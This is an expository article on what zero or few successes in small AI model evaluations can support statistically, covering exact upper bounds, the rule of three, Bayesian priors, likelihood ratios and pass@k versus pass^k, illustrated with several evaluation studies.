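# Zero Successes in a Few Attempts: What Small Model Evaluations with Pass Criteria Fixed in Advance Can Show

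## Three claims that a row of failures can support

To evaluate an AI model, evaluators give it a task and record whether it succeeds. Most of these models are large language models, which generate text piece by piece, and the tasks range from school arithmetic to repairing software or working out the laws of an invented world. The same model can succeed on one try and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat the task. When each try is expensive, they often stop after about five, and sometimes all five fail. They then have to decide whether to claim that the model always fails the task, that it seldom succeeds, or only that it failed these five times.

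Evaluators always test a model as part of a configuration, which is one version of the model with one prompt, one set of tools, one choice of sampling settings and one budget. A new prompt makes a new configuration, even if the model's name stays the same. An attempt is one fresh run of a configuration on a task, with nothing carried over from earlier runs, and the attempts under one configuration are its repeats. The pass criterion is the written rule that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. The scorer applies that rule and may be code, a person or another language model. A scorer can misapply the criterion. For example, if the criterion for a sum is "the answer equals 42", careless scoring code may reject "42.0". Terms vary in the field. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls an attempt a trial and a scorer a grader in its engineering guidance of January 2026.

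### Why repeats of one configuration differ

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software draws a token from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so every repeat should be identical.

In practice, setting the temperature to 0 usually doesn't make a model's output repeatable. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. The completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

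The cause is that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally makes a different token the most likely one. From then on, the model is continuing a different text. When He swapped in routines whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

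Over a long task such differences grow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes runs of coding agents, language models that edit and test software over many steps, that diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then drifted further apart because each difference changed the context for the next token. How much this affects scores depends on the evaluation. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores was noise between runs, even after the researchers excluded runs that missed a minimum hurdle. Some repeats of one configuration also cleared the hurdle while others missed it, far more often on a redshift estimation task than on the other tasks. The estimated share was smaller in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), where the researchers made five extra runs of one configuration on each of 29 tasks. Variation between runs made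 up roughly a third of the total, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval about 15% to 61%).

### Why evaluators stop at about five

More repeats would help. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that a comparison between two agents needs about 9 runs of each to detect an improvement of two percentage points, and 36 to detect an improvement of one. These figures apply to an average over many tasks, not to a zero on a single task. The paper also acknowledges that the cost of repeated runs is a real concern for academic groups with little computing power.

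Researchers sometimes report what more repetition would have cost. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), running every combination in the design three times would have taken 96 runs and cost about $7,500. The researchers repeated only a selection, and six of the nine combinations they chose for checking their own methods used the configuration that was cheapest to rerun. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) also trades repetition against cost, with 16 evaluations of each item on some benchmarks and 8 on those where a single run cost much more.

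Each added repeat also has to be run for every combination in a design. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* ran 432 combinations five times each, for a total of 2,160 runs, and a sixth repeat would have added 432 more. Even with five, the confidence interval around each combination's mean score stayed wide. Evaluators who want many repeats usually have to give up breadth. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) kept to one task, which allowed 52 runs for each pairing it compared. Many evaluators stop at five for budget reasons rather than statistical ones.

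### Five trials in each of three physics worlds

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (June 2026), Dong Zhang asked whether a model can reason within a physics that contradicts what it learned in training. Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds.

In the F=mv world, force determines a body's speed rather than its acceleration, as it would in ordinary mechanics. A block reaches full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant the pull ends. The Aristotelian world follows a historical theory in which heavy bodies fall faster than light ones and smoke rises on its own. This world is difficult for models because the theory appears in their training data mostly as an example of error. In Decay World, every directly measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a pendulum, the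 temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit.

Each attempt, which Zhang calls a trial, has four stages. First, the model reads 10 to 12 plain descriptions of what happens in the world and proposes rules that explain them, without using banned terms such as "mass" and "energy". Second, it rewrites its rules so that somebody else could apply them. Third, it predicts what will happen in new situations. In Decay World, for example, tea sealed at 400 kelvin in a perfectly insulated chamber should fall to about 219 kelvin after a minute. Fourth, it checks its own work for mistakes. Each stage runs in a fresh session, which carries over only the final text from earlier stages.

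The pass criterion is composite, meaning that a trial must pass on the rules, the rewritten rules and every prediction. In the F=mv and Aristotelian worlds, but not in Decay World, the organisation of the rules must also pass (for example, there must be no duplicates and no rule without an observation behind it). The review stage is marked, but its mark does not count towards the pass. Two language models, one Claude and one GPT, did the scoring. Their disagreements exceeded the 25% limit in all three worlds, and a human auditor then settled the disputed verdicts. Zhang fixed the criteria before the trials began.

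Each model had five trials in each world, 45 in all. These are the passes:

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F=mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Four of the nine combinations of model and world had no successes. A zero can be just one trial away from a nonzero result, even though it looks starker. Gemini's results in the F=mv and Aristotelian worlds, for example, differ by one trial.

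These repeats could vary. Zhang's protocol requests temperature 0 only where the provider offers the setting, and otherwise uses the provider's default. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, so requesting 0 would have had no effect on that model's trials.

When scoring involves a person, labour can limit the number of repeats long before the price of computing does. That price does not explain why Zhang stopped at five trials per model. *PhysLit* (2026), Zhang's public repository under the account name dongzhang84, lists the costs of an earlier Aristotelian round of the same size. The 60 calls to the tested models cost about $5.76, and the 120 calls to the judges about $8.23. But the two judges disagreed on 22 verdicts, and a person had to settle each one. Another five trials per model would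 have cost about $14 more and, at the same rate of disagreement, left the auditor with 22 more verdicts to settle.

### What 0/5 can mean

Suppose a bent coin lands heads with some unknown frequency. Its success rate, p, is the share of heads in an endless series of tosses. For a configuration, p is the long-run share of attempts that would pass if someone kept making them. Five tosses give an observed share, which only estimates p. A coin with a success rate of 20% lands tails five times in a row about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so five tails don't show that a coin never lands heads. A fair coin does this one time in 32, so five tails are some evidence against a fair coin but very little against the 20% one.

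That multiplication is valid only if the tosses are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. Someone who tosses a coin once and writes down the result five times still has evidence from only one toss. Similarly, if Zhang's models had returned identical text in every trial, the five trials would have provided no more evidence than one.

A confidence level describes how reliable a method is over many uses. Suppose many people each toss a different bent coin five times and use the result to calculate an upper bound, the highest success rate that the tosses do not rule out. If the method has a confidence level of 95%, then in the long run at least 95 in 100 people will get a bound that is no lower than their own coin's true success rate. The others will get a bound that is too low, and they can't tell this from their five tosses. The 95% is not the probability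 that one particular coin's success rate lies below its bound.

With this in hand, three different claims can follow a row of five failures:

1. The configuration passed none of its five attempts.
2. The configuration's success rate is below some stated value.
3. The configuration, or the model, cannot do the task.

The claim that no attempt passed describes an observed result, written 0/5 for five attempts. To support it, evaluators need little more than an honest count of every attempt they made, a pass criterion, and a scorer that applied it. The claim covers only those five attempts, so it remains true even if a sixth passes.

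A claim about the success rate extends beyond those runs to attempts nobody has made. It needs a number and a confidence level, since "rarely succeeds" is too vague for any data to contradict. The attempts also need to be independent or nearly so, with some assurance that the scorer would have recorded any success. The claim applies only to the configuration that the evaluators ran. Zero successes in five attempts supports an upper bound of about 45% at 95% confidence, which is probably a good deal higher than most people would guess from five failures.

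An inability claim is far stronger. It means that the configuration's success rate is exactly zero, however many attempts it gets, so a single genuine pass refutes it. If the claim is about the model, it must also hold across other prompts, tools and budgets. A run of failures cannot establish inability alone, because a coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses also produces very long runs of tails. The claim needs other evidence, such as proof that the answer depends on a file the configuration cannot open.

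Evaluators easily slide from one claim to another. In the study's limitations, Zhang writes that five trials per model and world are "descriptive, not statistical inference", and that the counts are too small to show that one model is reliably better than another in a given world. The claims concern patterns in the 45 trials, not a wider population of trials, and Zhang adds that other models or prompts might behave differently. This careful position stays with the observed zero. Yet in discussing Decay World, Zhang writes that the model "cannot compute the decay using the framework's rule". Taken literally, this is a claim of inability, and the study's more detailed results count against it, since 37 of the 60 numerical predictions in Decay World were correct. Zhang may well have meant it as shorthand for what went wrong in those trials, but a reader who sees only "0/15" in the abstract cannot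 tell which claim is intended.

Calling the counts descriptive is a fair warning, but it leaves open what a reader may infer from them. The coin example suggests that five failures carry some information about the next attempt. Zhang's total of 0/15 combines attempts by three different models, so it does not support the lower upper bound, about 18%, that fifteen independent failures by one configuration would give.

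## What zero successes in a few attempts rule out

Five failures in five attempts are strong evidence against a high success rate but almost no evidence against a low one. A short calculation gives an upper bound on the success rate, assuming the attempts are independent. If they tend to fail together, the true upper bound is higher.

### The exact upper bound

A configuration with success rate p fails all n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If its success rate is 60%, the chance that it fails all five of five attempts is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

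The higher the success rate, the more surprising a row of failures would be. At 95% confidence, evaluators rule out every rate at which the row had a chance of 5% or less. The upper bound is the rate at which the chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five attempts, the fifth root of 0.05 is about 0.549, so the upper bound is about 45%.

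Scholz (2007) derives this formula in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* as a special case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, and proves that the confidence level holds whatever the true rate is. If the true rate is 50%, the bound from five attempts falls below it only when all five fail, which happens 3.1% of the time. If the true rate is 30%, the bound can't fall below it, because the lowest bound that five attempts can produce is 45%. The 95% confidence level is a minimum, and for most true rates the bound holds more often than that.

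| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound | Chance of this result if the success rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 8 | 31% | 17% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 15 | 18% | 4% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.1% |

At 95% confidence, ruling out a success rate of 50% takes at least five failures in a row. Four in a row would still have a 6.25% chance of happening at that rate, which is above the 5% limit. An evaluator who sees zero successes in five attempts can therefore say that the configuration fails more often than it passes, but little more. With the same five failures, the upper bound on the success rate is 37% at 90% confidence and 60% at 99%.

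Each of the four zeros in Zhang's study has this same bound of 45%, but how much a zero shows about Decay World's difficulty depends on how the model did in the F=mv world. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials there. If its success rate in Decay World were also 60%, it would have had about a 1% chance of failing all five trials. The same calculation gives about 8% for GPT-5.5, which passed two of five in the F=mv world, and 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed one. The F=mv success rates are rough estimates from five trials. Even so, Claude's zero is a fairly good sign that Decay World is harder for it than the F=mv world, while Gemini's zero is no sign of such a difference.

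### How many zeros a lower bound takes

An evaluator can also start from the success rate to exclude, p, and solve for the number of attempts needed. This is the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of 1 − p, rounded up. Halving p roughly doubles the number of attempts. Ruling out a success rate of 20% or higher takes 14 attempts without a pass, while 10% takes 29, 5% takes 59, and 1% takes 299.

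Under Zhang's protocol, 299 trials of one model in one world would cost about $280 at the prices of the earlier Aristotelian round, which is affordable. But if the two judges disagreed as often as they did in that round, a person would have to settle about 440 verdicts.

All of these attempts also have to fail. Scholz advises engineers who want to show that a defect rate is below one in a thousand to plan 3,000 trials and hope to see no defects. An evaluator who plans 14 attempts to show that a pass rate is below 20% has only a 49% chance of seeing 14 failures if the true rate is 5%. If one of the 14 attempts passes, the upper bound rises to about 30%, even though the true rate is well under 20%.

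Evaluators can add attempts after looking at the results without spoiling this guarantee, as long as nothing has passed, though doing so spoils many other statistical guarantees. The method wrongly rules out a true pass rate of 20% only if the first 14 attempts all fail, and the chance of that is 4.4% however often the evaluators check the results. So they can run five attempts, see five failures, and continue to 14. They must count every attempt from the first, and once one passes they need a different formula.

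### The rule of three at small numbers

Doctors had to interpret zeros long before AI evaluators did, for example when a surgeon had operated on forty patients without a death. In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand offered a shortcut in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*: after n cases without the event, the 95% upper bound on the event's probability is about 3/n. The exact bound is 1 − e^(−2.996/n), where −2.996 is the natural logarithm of 0.05. When n is large, this is very close to 3/n.

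The rule of three is inaccurate when n is small. For 0/5 it gives an upper bound of 60%, while the exact bound is 45%. For 0/3 it gives 100%, which rules out nothing. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons only for more than 30 patients, and Scholz suggests an n of 100 or more for the last step of the approximation.

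In his own letter in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne reports that 3/n overshoots the exact figure by 20% or more when n is below 9, and by nearly 8% when n is 20. He proposes 3/(n + 1.7) instead. For five attempts that gives 44.8%, which is close enough to the exact figure for a rough calculation.

Browne also miswrote the exact formula, which he complained few people outside statistics know, using 0.95 in place of 0.05. For 0/5, the mistaken version gives an upper bound of 1% instead of 45%. That version is actually the formula for the 95% lower bound after one pass in n attempts. An evaluator with 1/5 can therefore say either that the success rate is at least 1% or that it is at most 66%, each at 95% confidence. At the low end of the range, one pass rules out only rates below 1%, which zero passes would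 leave open, but this is enough to rule out the inability claim.

### Why the usual error bar vanishes

Most error bars in AI evaluation come from the standard error, which estimates how much an observed success rate would vary from one set of attempts to the next. For a success rate s from n attempts, the standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of s.

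If s is zero, so is the standard error. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that five failures prove inability. This happens because the formula estimates variation from the observed results, and five identical results show none. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) describes the same problem in medical research, where the common approximate methods cannot be applied when a study has no adverse events, and researchers often reported no interval.

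With five attempts, the standard-error interval doesn't make sense for any score, not only zero. One pass gives an interval from −15% to 55%, and two passes give −3% to 83%. The intervals for three and four passes extend above 100% by 3 and 15 percentage points, and five passes give a single point at 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not use this interval with fewer than a few hundred data points. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, and a handful of passes and failures is too few for that approximation. The paper reports both faults in published results, including those from a 20-question benchmark in which language models spelled out strings with 26 tools, one for each letter, and from a 15-question mathematics competition.

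They also measured each type of interval's coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true success rate, using simulated evaluations whose true rates they knew. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results), or 80,000 in all. At 100 results, the 95% standard-error intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and at the smaller sizes they did so less often.

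Most of the gap in coverage at 100 attempts comes from data sets that are all failures or all passes. When true rates are spread evenly, every score from 0/100 to 100/100 is equally likely, so about 2% of data sets score 0/100 or 100/100. Their standard-error intervals have no width and miss the true rate. With five attempts there are only six possible scores, so a third of data sets end in 0/5 or 5/5. Under Bowyer and colleagues' assumptions, the actual coverage of "95%" standard-error intervals on five attempts works out to about 64%.

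### Six other answers for 0/5

Several better methods exist, and they disagree about 0/5:

| Method | Highest success rate it leaves open after 0/5 |
|---|---|
| Standard error | 0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior, one-sided | 39% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 43% |
| Exact bound, one-sided | 45% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior, two-sided | 46% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 52% |
| Rule of three | 60% |

Much of this spread comes from the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided interval. A two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% allowance for error equally between its two ends, so Clopper and Pearson's version solves (1 − p)⁵ = 0.025 and gives an upper bound of 52%. After zero successes, the lower end is 0%, which can't be too high, so half of the allowance goes unused. The 52% is therefore an upper bound at 97.5% confidence, and the same method gives 45% at 95% confidence.

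Wilson's interval, from 1927, corrects the standard-error formula. It contains the true rates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed share. After n failures and no successes, the top of the interval is 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 43% for five failures. If the true rate were just above 43%, the chance of five failures would still be nearly 6%, so Wilson's upper bound has a confidence level of about 94%.

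Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, and consider Clopper-Pearson wider than necessary. Scholz prefers Clopper-Pearson for rare events such as accidents and treats the extra width as a precaution. They disagree partly about what an interval should guarantee. Wilson's interval is right about 95% of the time averaged over many true rates, while Clopper-Pearson, the exact method, is right at least 95% of the time for each true rate. An observed zero points to the very end of the range, where an average over all rates offers little reassurance, so the exact one-sided bound is the safer default, and it can be computed on a pocket calculator.

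The two-sided Bayesian interval returned by Bowyer and colleagues' published code can mislead when there are no successes. For 0/5 it runs from 0.4% to 46%, which excludes zero. If a configuration's true rate is 0.1%, nearly every set of five attempts will be 0/5, and nearly every interval will miss the true rate. Their main simulation could hardly have revealed this, since only 0.4% of its true rates would fall between zero and 0.4%. An evaluator trying to tell rare success from inability is concerned with rates in that range, and should use a one-sided interval.

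### Posterior estimates

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each success rate was before the attempts. It multiplies the prior at each rate by the probability of the results at that rate. Rescaling the products to total 1 gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each rate is after the attempts. Unlike a confidence level, a posterior gives the probability that this configuration's success rate lies below some value, if one accepts the prior.

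The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After five failures, the posterior is proportional to (1 − p)⁵, and the probability that the success rate lies below x is 1 − (1 − x)⁶. Setting that probability to 95% gives x = 39%. This equals the exact bound for six failures, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one more failed attempt.

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of the posterior instead of pass@k, an estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. After five failures, pass@k is 0 for every k up to five and gives no indication of uncertainty. With a uniform prior, the evaluator in effect adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the real results. Five real failures then become one pass in seven attempts, for an estimated success rate of 14% with a standard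 deviation of 12 percentage points.

Even for a configuration that has never passed, the 14% estimate is a better guide to future attempts than the observed pass rate of 0%. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at least one pass in the next five attempts is 5/11, or about 45% (it matches the upper bound only by coincidence). Without other grounds for expecting failure, an evaluator who predicts another 0/5 has only about a 55% chance of being right.

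Hariri and colleagues' evidence is mostly about rankings. They gave eleven models the questions from four mathematics competitions, up to 80 times each, and measured how many attempts it took for a ranking to settle on the one from all 80. Rankings by posterior mean settled after about 44 attempts on one competition and 27 on another, compared with about 70 and 49 for pass@k. They also prove that under a uniform prior, the posterior mean always ranks models in the same order as the plain average. For a model with zero successes, the method therefore adds a sensible estimate and a measure of uncertainty but doesn't change the model's rank.

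Posteriors also allow a direct comparison between two scores. Gemini passed no trials in the Aristotelian world and one in the F=mv world. With a uniform prior for each, the probability that its true success rate is higher in the F=mv world is 77%, which is weak evidence. GPT-5.5 passed four trials in the Aristotelian world, and the probability that its true success rate there is higher than Gemini's is about 99%. Zhang warns that five trials are too few to rank the models, which is right for most pairs but rather too cautious for this one. However, this is the widest gap in the study, and a gap chosen for its size needs stronger evidence.

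Hariri and colleagues suggest that evaluators could sometimes use a more informative prior, such as an older version's results when testing a new version. Their method adds the old results to the new ones at full weight. If the older version had failed all 20 of its attempts, five failures in five attempts by the new one would give an estimated success rate of 1/27, or 4%, instead of 14%. This is sensible if the two versions are nearly the same, but if the evaluation is meant to find out whether the new version has improved, using the old results this way assumes much of the answer. They leave a full study of such priors to later work.

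Some evaluators replace a zero with a small number just so their formulas will run. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked new models against six reference models, which they had tested ten times on each question. Where a reference model failed all ten, they entered its success rate as 1% to avoid dividing by zero. Ten failures are compatible with any rate up to 26%, and the posterior mean under a uniform prior is 8%. Entering 1% instead of 8% acts as a strong prior, because it makes a correct answer to that question look about eight times less likely for a model at that level.

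### The dispute over priors for zero counts

The choice among standard priors matters a good deal when a few attempts produce no successes, though it hardly matters with hundreds of results. Statisticians have been arguing for decades about which prior to use when there are no successes.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reactions. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. Even before seeing these results, few radiologists would have thought such a high risk likely.

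Winkler and colleagues first tried priors that statisticians call noninformative because they are meant to add nothing to the data. These include the uniform prior and one named after Harold Jeffreys, which puts extra weight near 0 and near 1. Others in the family put even more weight there. Observing zero successes removes the weight near 1 but leaves the weight near 0. The 95% point of the posterior for the new agent therefore ranged from 1.8% down to almost zero, depending on the prior. The range is wider with fewer observations. Its upper end is 24% for 0/10 and 39% for 0/5, where Jeffreys's prior gives about 31%. They concluded that using such a prior does not make an analysis of a zero objective, and that analysts should build a prior from what they know.

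Their own prior for the new agent had a mean equal to the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and a 95% probability that the risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the estimated risk fell to 0.022%, about a seventh of the old agent's. That drop is surprisingly large, because the data are only weak evidence of a difference. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The estimate fell so far because the prior put most of its weight very close to zero. A prior with the same mean but less weight near zero (equivalent to one imaginary reaction in 667 patients) would have moved only from 0.15% to 0.12%. An analyst who specifies a prior by its mean and one percentile, as they did, can assume much more than intended.

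*A Comparison of BayesLaplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2008) deals with the case of zero events. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), the same authors showed that, among common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three. They favoured the uniform prior over the other noninformative priors. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, defended it again for results with more than two categories, where a rival prior fails if any category has a count of zero. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, questions whether the conventional priors are neutral, because they pull the posterior towards the edge or the middle of the range, most strongly when events are few.

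For 0/5, the uniform prior seems better than Jeffreys's for an evaluator who wants to avoid overclaiming. Jeffreys's prior adds weight near zero before any attempt, which makes five failures look more conclusive. But Winkler and colleagues are right that using the uniform prior is still a choice. In his reply to the two letters, Winkler said that researchers have an obligation to think hard about the prior when the sample is small. He asked them to report the data, commit to a prior, and show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable ones.

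Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating an upper bound as a best guess. The newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive for a disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. If the doctors had used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. Using the average of a posterior that included experts' knowledge of the test, it was about 5%. Assuming a high false-positive rate looks cautious but makes the diagnosis falsely reassuring. Similarly, 45% is a cautious figure for someone worried that a model might succeed at a dangerous task, but a company that needs the task done would be reckless to plan on it.

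### "Never" against "rarely"

None of the priors so far can support a claim that the model is unable to do the task. Each spreads its probability over a continuous range of success rates, so the probability that the rate is exactly zero is zero before the attempts and remains zero even after a million failures. To test inability, an evaluator has to treat it as a separate hypothesis with its own nonzero prior probability.

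The simplest way is to compare the probability of the results under two hypotheses, a comparison known as a likelihood ratio. If the configuration can never pass, five failures are certain. If it passes 10% of the time, they have a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. So 0/5 favours "never" over "10% of the time" by 1/0.59, or only 1.7 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on the rival:

| Rival success rate | How strongly 0/5 favours "never" |
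|---|---|
| 50% | 32 to 1 |
| 20% | 3.1 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 5% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1% | 1.05 to 1 |

In the second letter, Eddings recommends reporting results in this form because it requires no prior. He notes that statisticians who work with likelihood ratios often use 8 and 32 as benchmarks. Five failures favour "never" over a 50% success rate by 32 to 1, which just reaches the higher benchmark, but against a 10% rate they fall far short of the lower one. Favouring "never" by 8 to 1 would take 20 failures against a 10% rate and 207 against a 1% rate.

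A likelihood ratio compares "never" with one rival rate at a time, but an evaluator usually has a range in mind. Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds that the configuration can't do the task at all, and thinks that if it can, every success rate p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Five failures are certain if the configuration can't do the task, and otherwise have a probability equal to the average of (1 − p)⁵ over that range, which is 1/6. Observing five failures therefore moves the odds from even to 6 to 1 in favor of inability, which is a posterior probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

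Most of this strong support for an inability claim comes from the high pass rates included in the alternative. Four fifths of that range lies above 20%, where five failures are unlikely, so the data count heavily against the alternative as a whole. Another evaluator might also start from even odds but know that the task is hard, and think that a configuration able to do it would pass at most 20% of the time. The average of (1 − p)⁵ from 0 to 0.2 is about 0.61. The odds of inability are then 1/0.61, or 1.6 to 1, and its posterior probability is 62%, up from 50% before the five failures.

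The result also depends on how likely inability seemed at the start:

| Probability of inability before the attempts | After 0/5, if other rates range over 0–100% | After 0/5, if they range over 0–20% | After 0/5, if they range over 0–5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 15% | 11% |
| 50% | 86% | 62% | 53% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% | 91% |

Five failures are weaker evidence of inability when an evaluator gives more weight to low success rates. An evaluator who allows rates up to 20% would need 29 failures to reach the 86% that the other evaluator reached with five. One who considers only rates up to 5% learns almost nothing from five failures. Giving more weight to low rates is often more realistic for hard tasks, because a model near the edge of its ability tends to pass occasionally before it passes often.

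The two evaluators disagree much less about what will happen next. Taking into account both inability and the remaining possible pass rates, the evaluator with the wide range gives the sixth attempt a 2% chance of passing, and the one with the narrow range gives it 3%. Five more failures would not surprise either of them or settle their disagreement about inability.

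## A low success rate and an inability to succeed

A configuration with a low success rate often gives the same result over five attempts as one that cannot succeed, but their results can differ over a hundred. At a success rate of 5%, 77% of evaluations with five attempts end in 0/5, while 99% of sets of 100 attempts contain at least one success.

| Success rate | Chance of 0/5 | Chance of a pass within 100 attempts | Chance of a pass within 1,000 attempts |
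|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 77% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 95% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who makes a thousand attempts will almost certainly succeed at a rate of 1% and will never succeed at a rate of zero.

People make that many attempts when each one takes little effort and a success is easy to recognise. A programmer with good automatic tests can let a coding agent try all night and keep the one version that passes. An attacker looking for a way into a network also needs only one attempt to work. By contrast, when a clerk uses a model to make payments, every wrong payment does harm and somebody has to find and reverse it.

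### At least one success, or every attempt a success

The programmer needs pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. The clerk needs pass^k, the chance that all k attempts pass. If the attempts are independent and the success rate is p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. At a success rate of 5%, pass@5 is 23% and pass^5 is about one in three million.

To estimate either measure, evaluators make n attempts, count the passes c, and look at every possible set of k attempts among the n:

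pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. In Zhang's F=mv world, Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials. Nine of the ten possible pairs of trials contain at least one pass, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%. Three of the ten pairs consist of two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%.

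Substituting the observed share of 60% for p in the formulas would give 84% for pass@2 and 36% for pass^2. The counting method is better because it is right on average, while substitution tends to underestimate pass@k and overestimate pass^k. Neither method is precise with five trials, and the counting method only works up to k = 5 because it needs at least k trials.

Pass@k and pass^k can rank models in opposite orders. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 simulated banking tasks. On the 25 tasks that involve talking to a simulated bank employee, Grok 4.7 passed at least once on 22 tasks but did not pass all eight attempts on any of them. GPT-6.1 Sol passed at least once on only 14 tasks, but passed all eight attempts on five of them. Grok therefore has a pass@8 of 88% and a pass^8 of 0%, compared with 56% and 20% for Sol. Their plain success rates,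 36.5% and 42.5%, are much closer. Rupawalla notes that an estimate of pass^k predicts fresh attempts only if the attempts are independent and the configuration stays the same.

A run of failures is good evidence that pass^k is low, but almost no evidence that pass@k is. The exact upper bound on the success rate is the rate at which n failures in a row have a 5% chance, so the upper bound on pass@n after n failures is always 95%. After 0/5, an evaluator can't rule out that 95% of future sets of five will contain a success, and for sets of 100 the upper bound is practically 100%. The upper bound on pass^5 is only 1.9%. An evaluator who has seen five failures can therefore tell the clerk not to rely on the configuration, but can't tell a security team that no attacker will get it to work.

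### What more attempts did to apparent zeros

A single failed attempt is the weakest evidence of an inability to succeed, because it rules out only success rates above 95%. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 tasks, each requiring a machine-checkable proof that a piece of systems software meets its specification. Nine combinations of model and agent program attempted each task once. All nine failed on 37 tasks, which went into a "hard" subset of the benchmark. Yang and colleagues caution that a repeated run might prove a few of them.

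Their repeat runs suggest that this is likely. In three of the software projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a second run at about 10% of the tasks it had failed. They also ran OpenAI's o4-mini three times on 100 randomly chosen tasks. It proved 41, 39 and 39 of them, but not the same ones each time, and it proved 56 at least once. So o4-mini proved 15 of the 59 tasks it had failed in its first run, although its success rate did not improve.

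A later success is less likely after eight failures than after only a few. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, tested a coding agent built on a small open model, Gemma 4 E4B. Each task was to fix a reported problem in a public Python project, and the agent succeeded if its fix passed hidden tests. It failed all eight runs on 83 of the 128 tasks. Nguyen also ran two modified versions of the agent alongside the original, four times each on every task. The modified versions therefore added eight runs on each of the 83 tasks. They succeeded in 10 of these 664 runs, solving seven of the tasks at least once. The other 76 tasks remained unsolved in all 16 runs.

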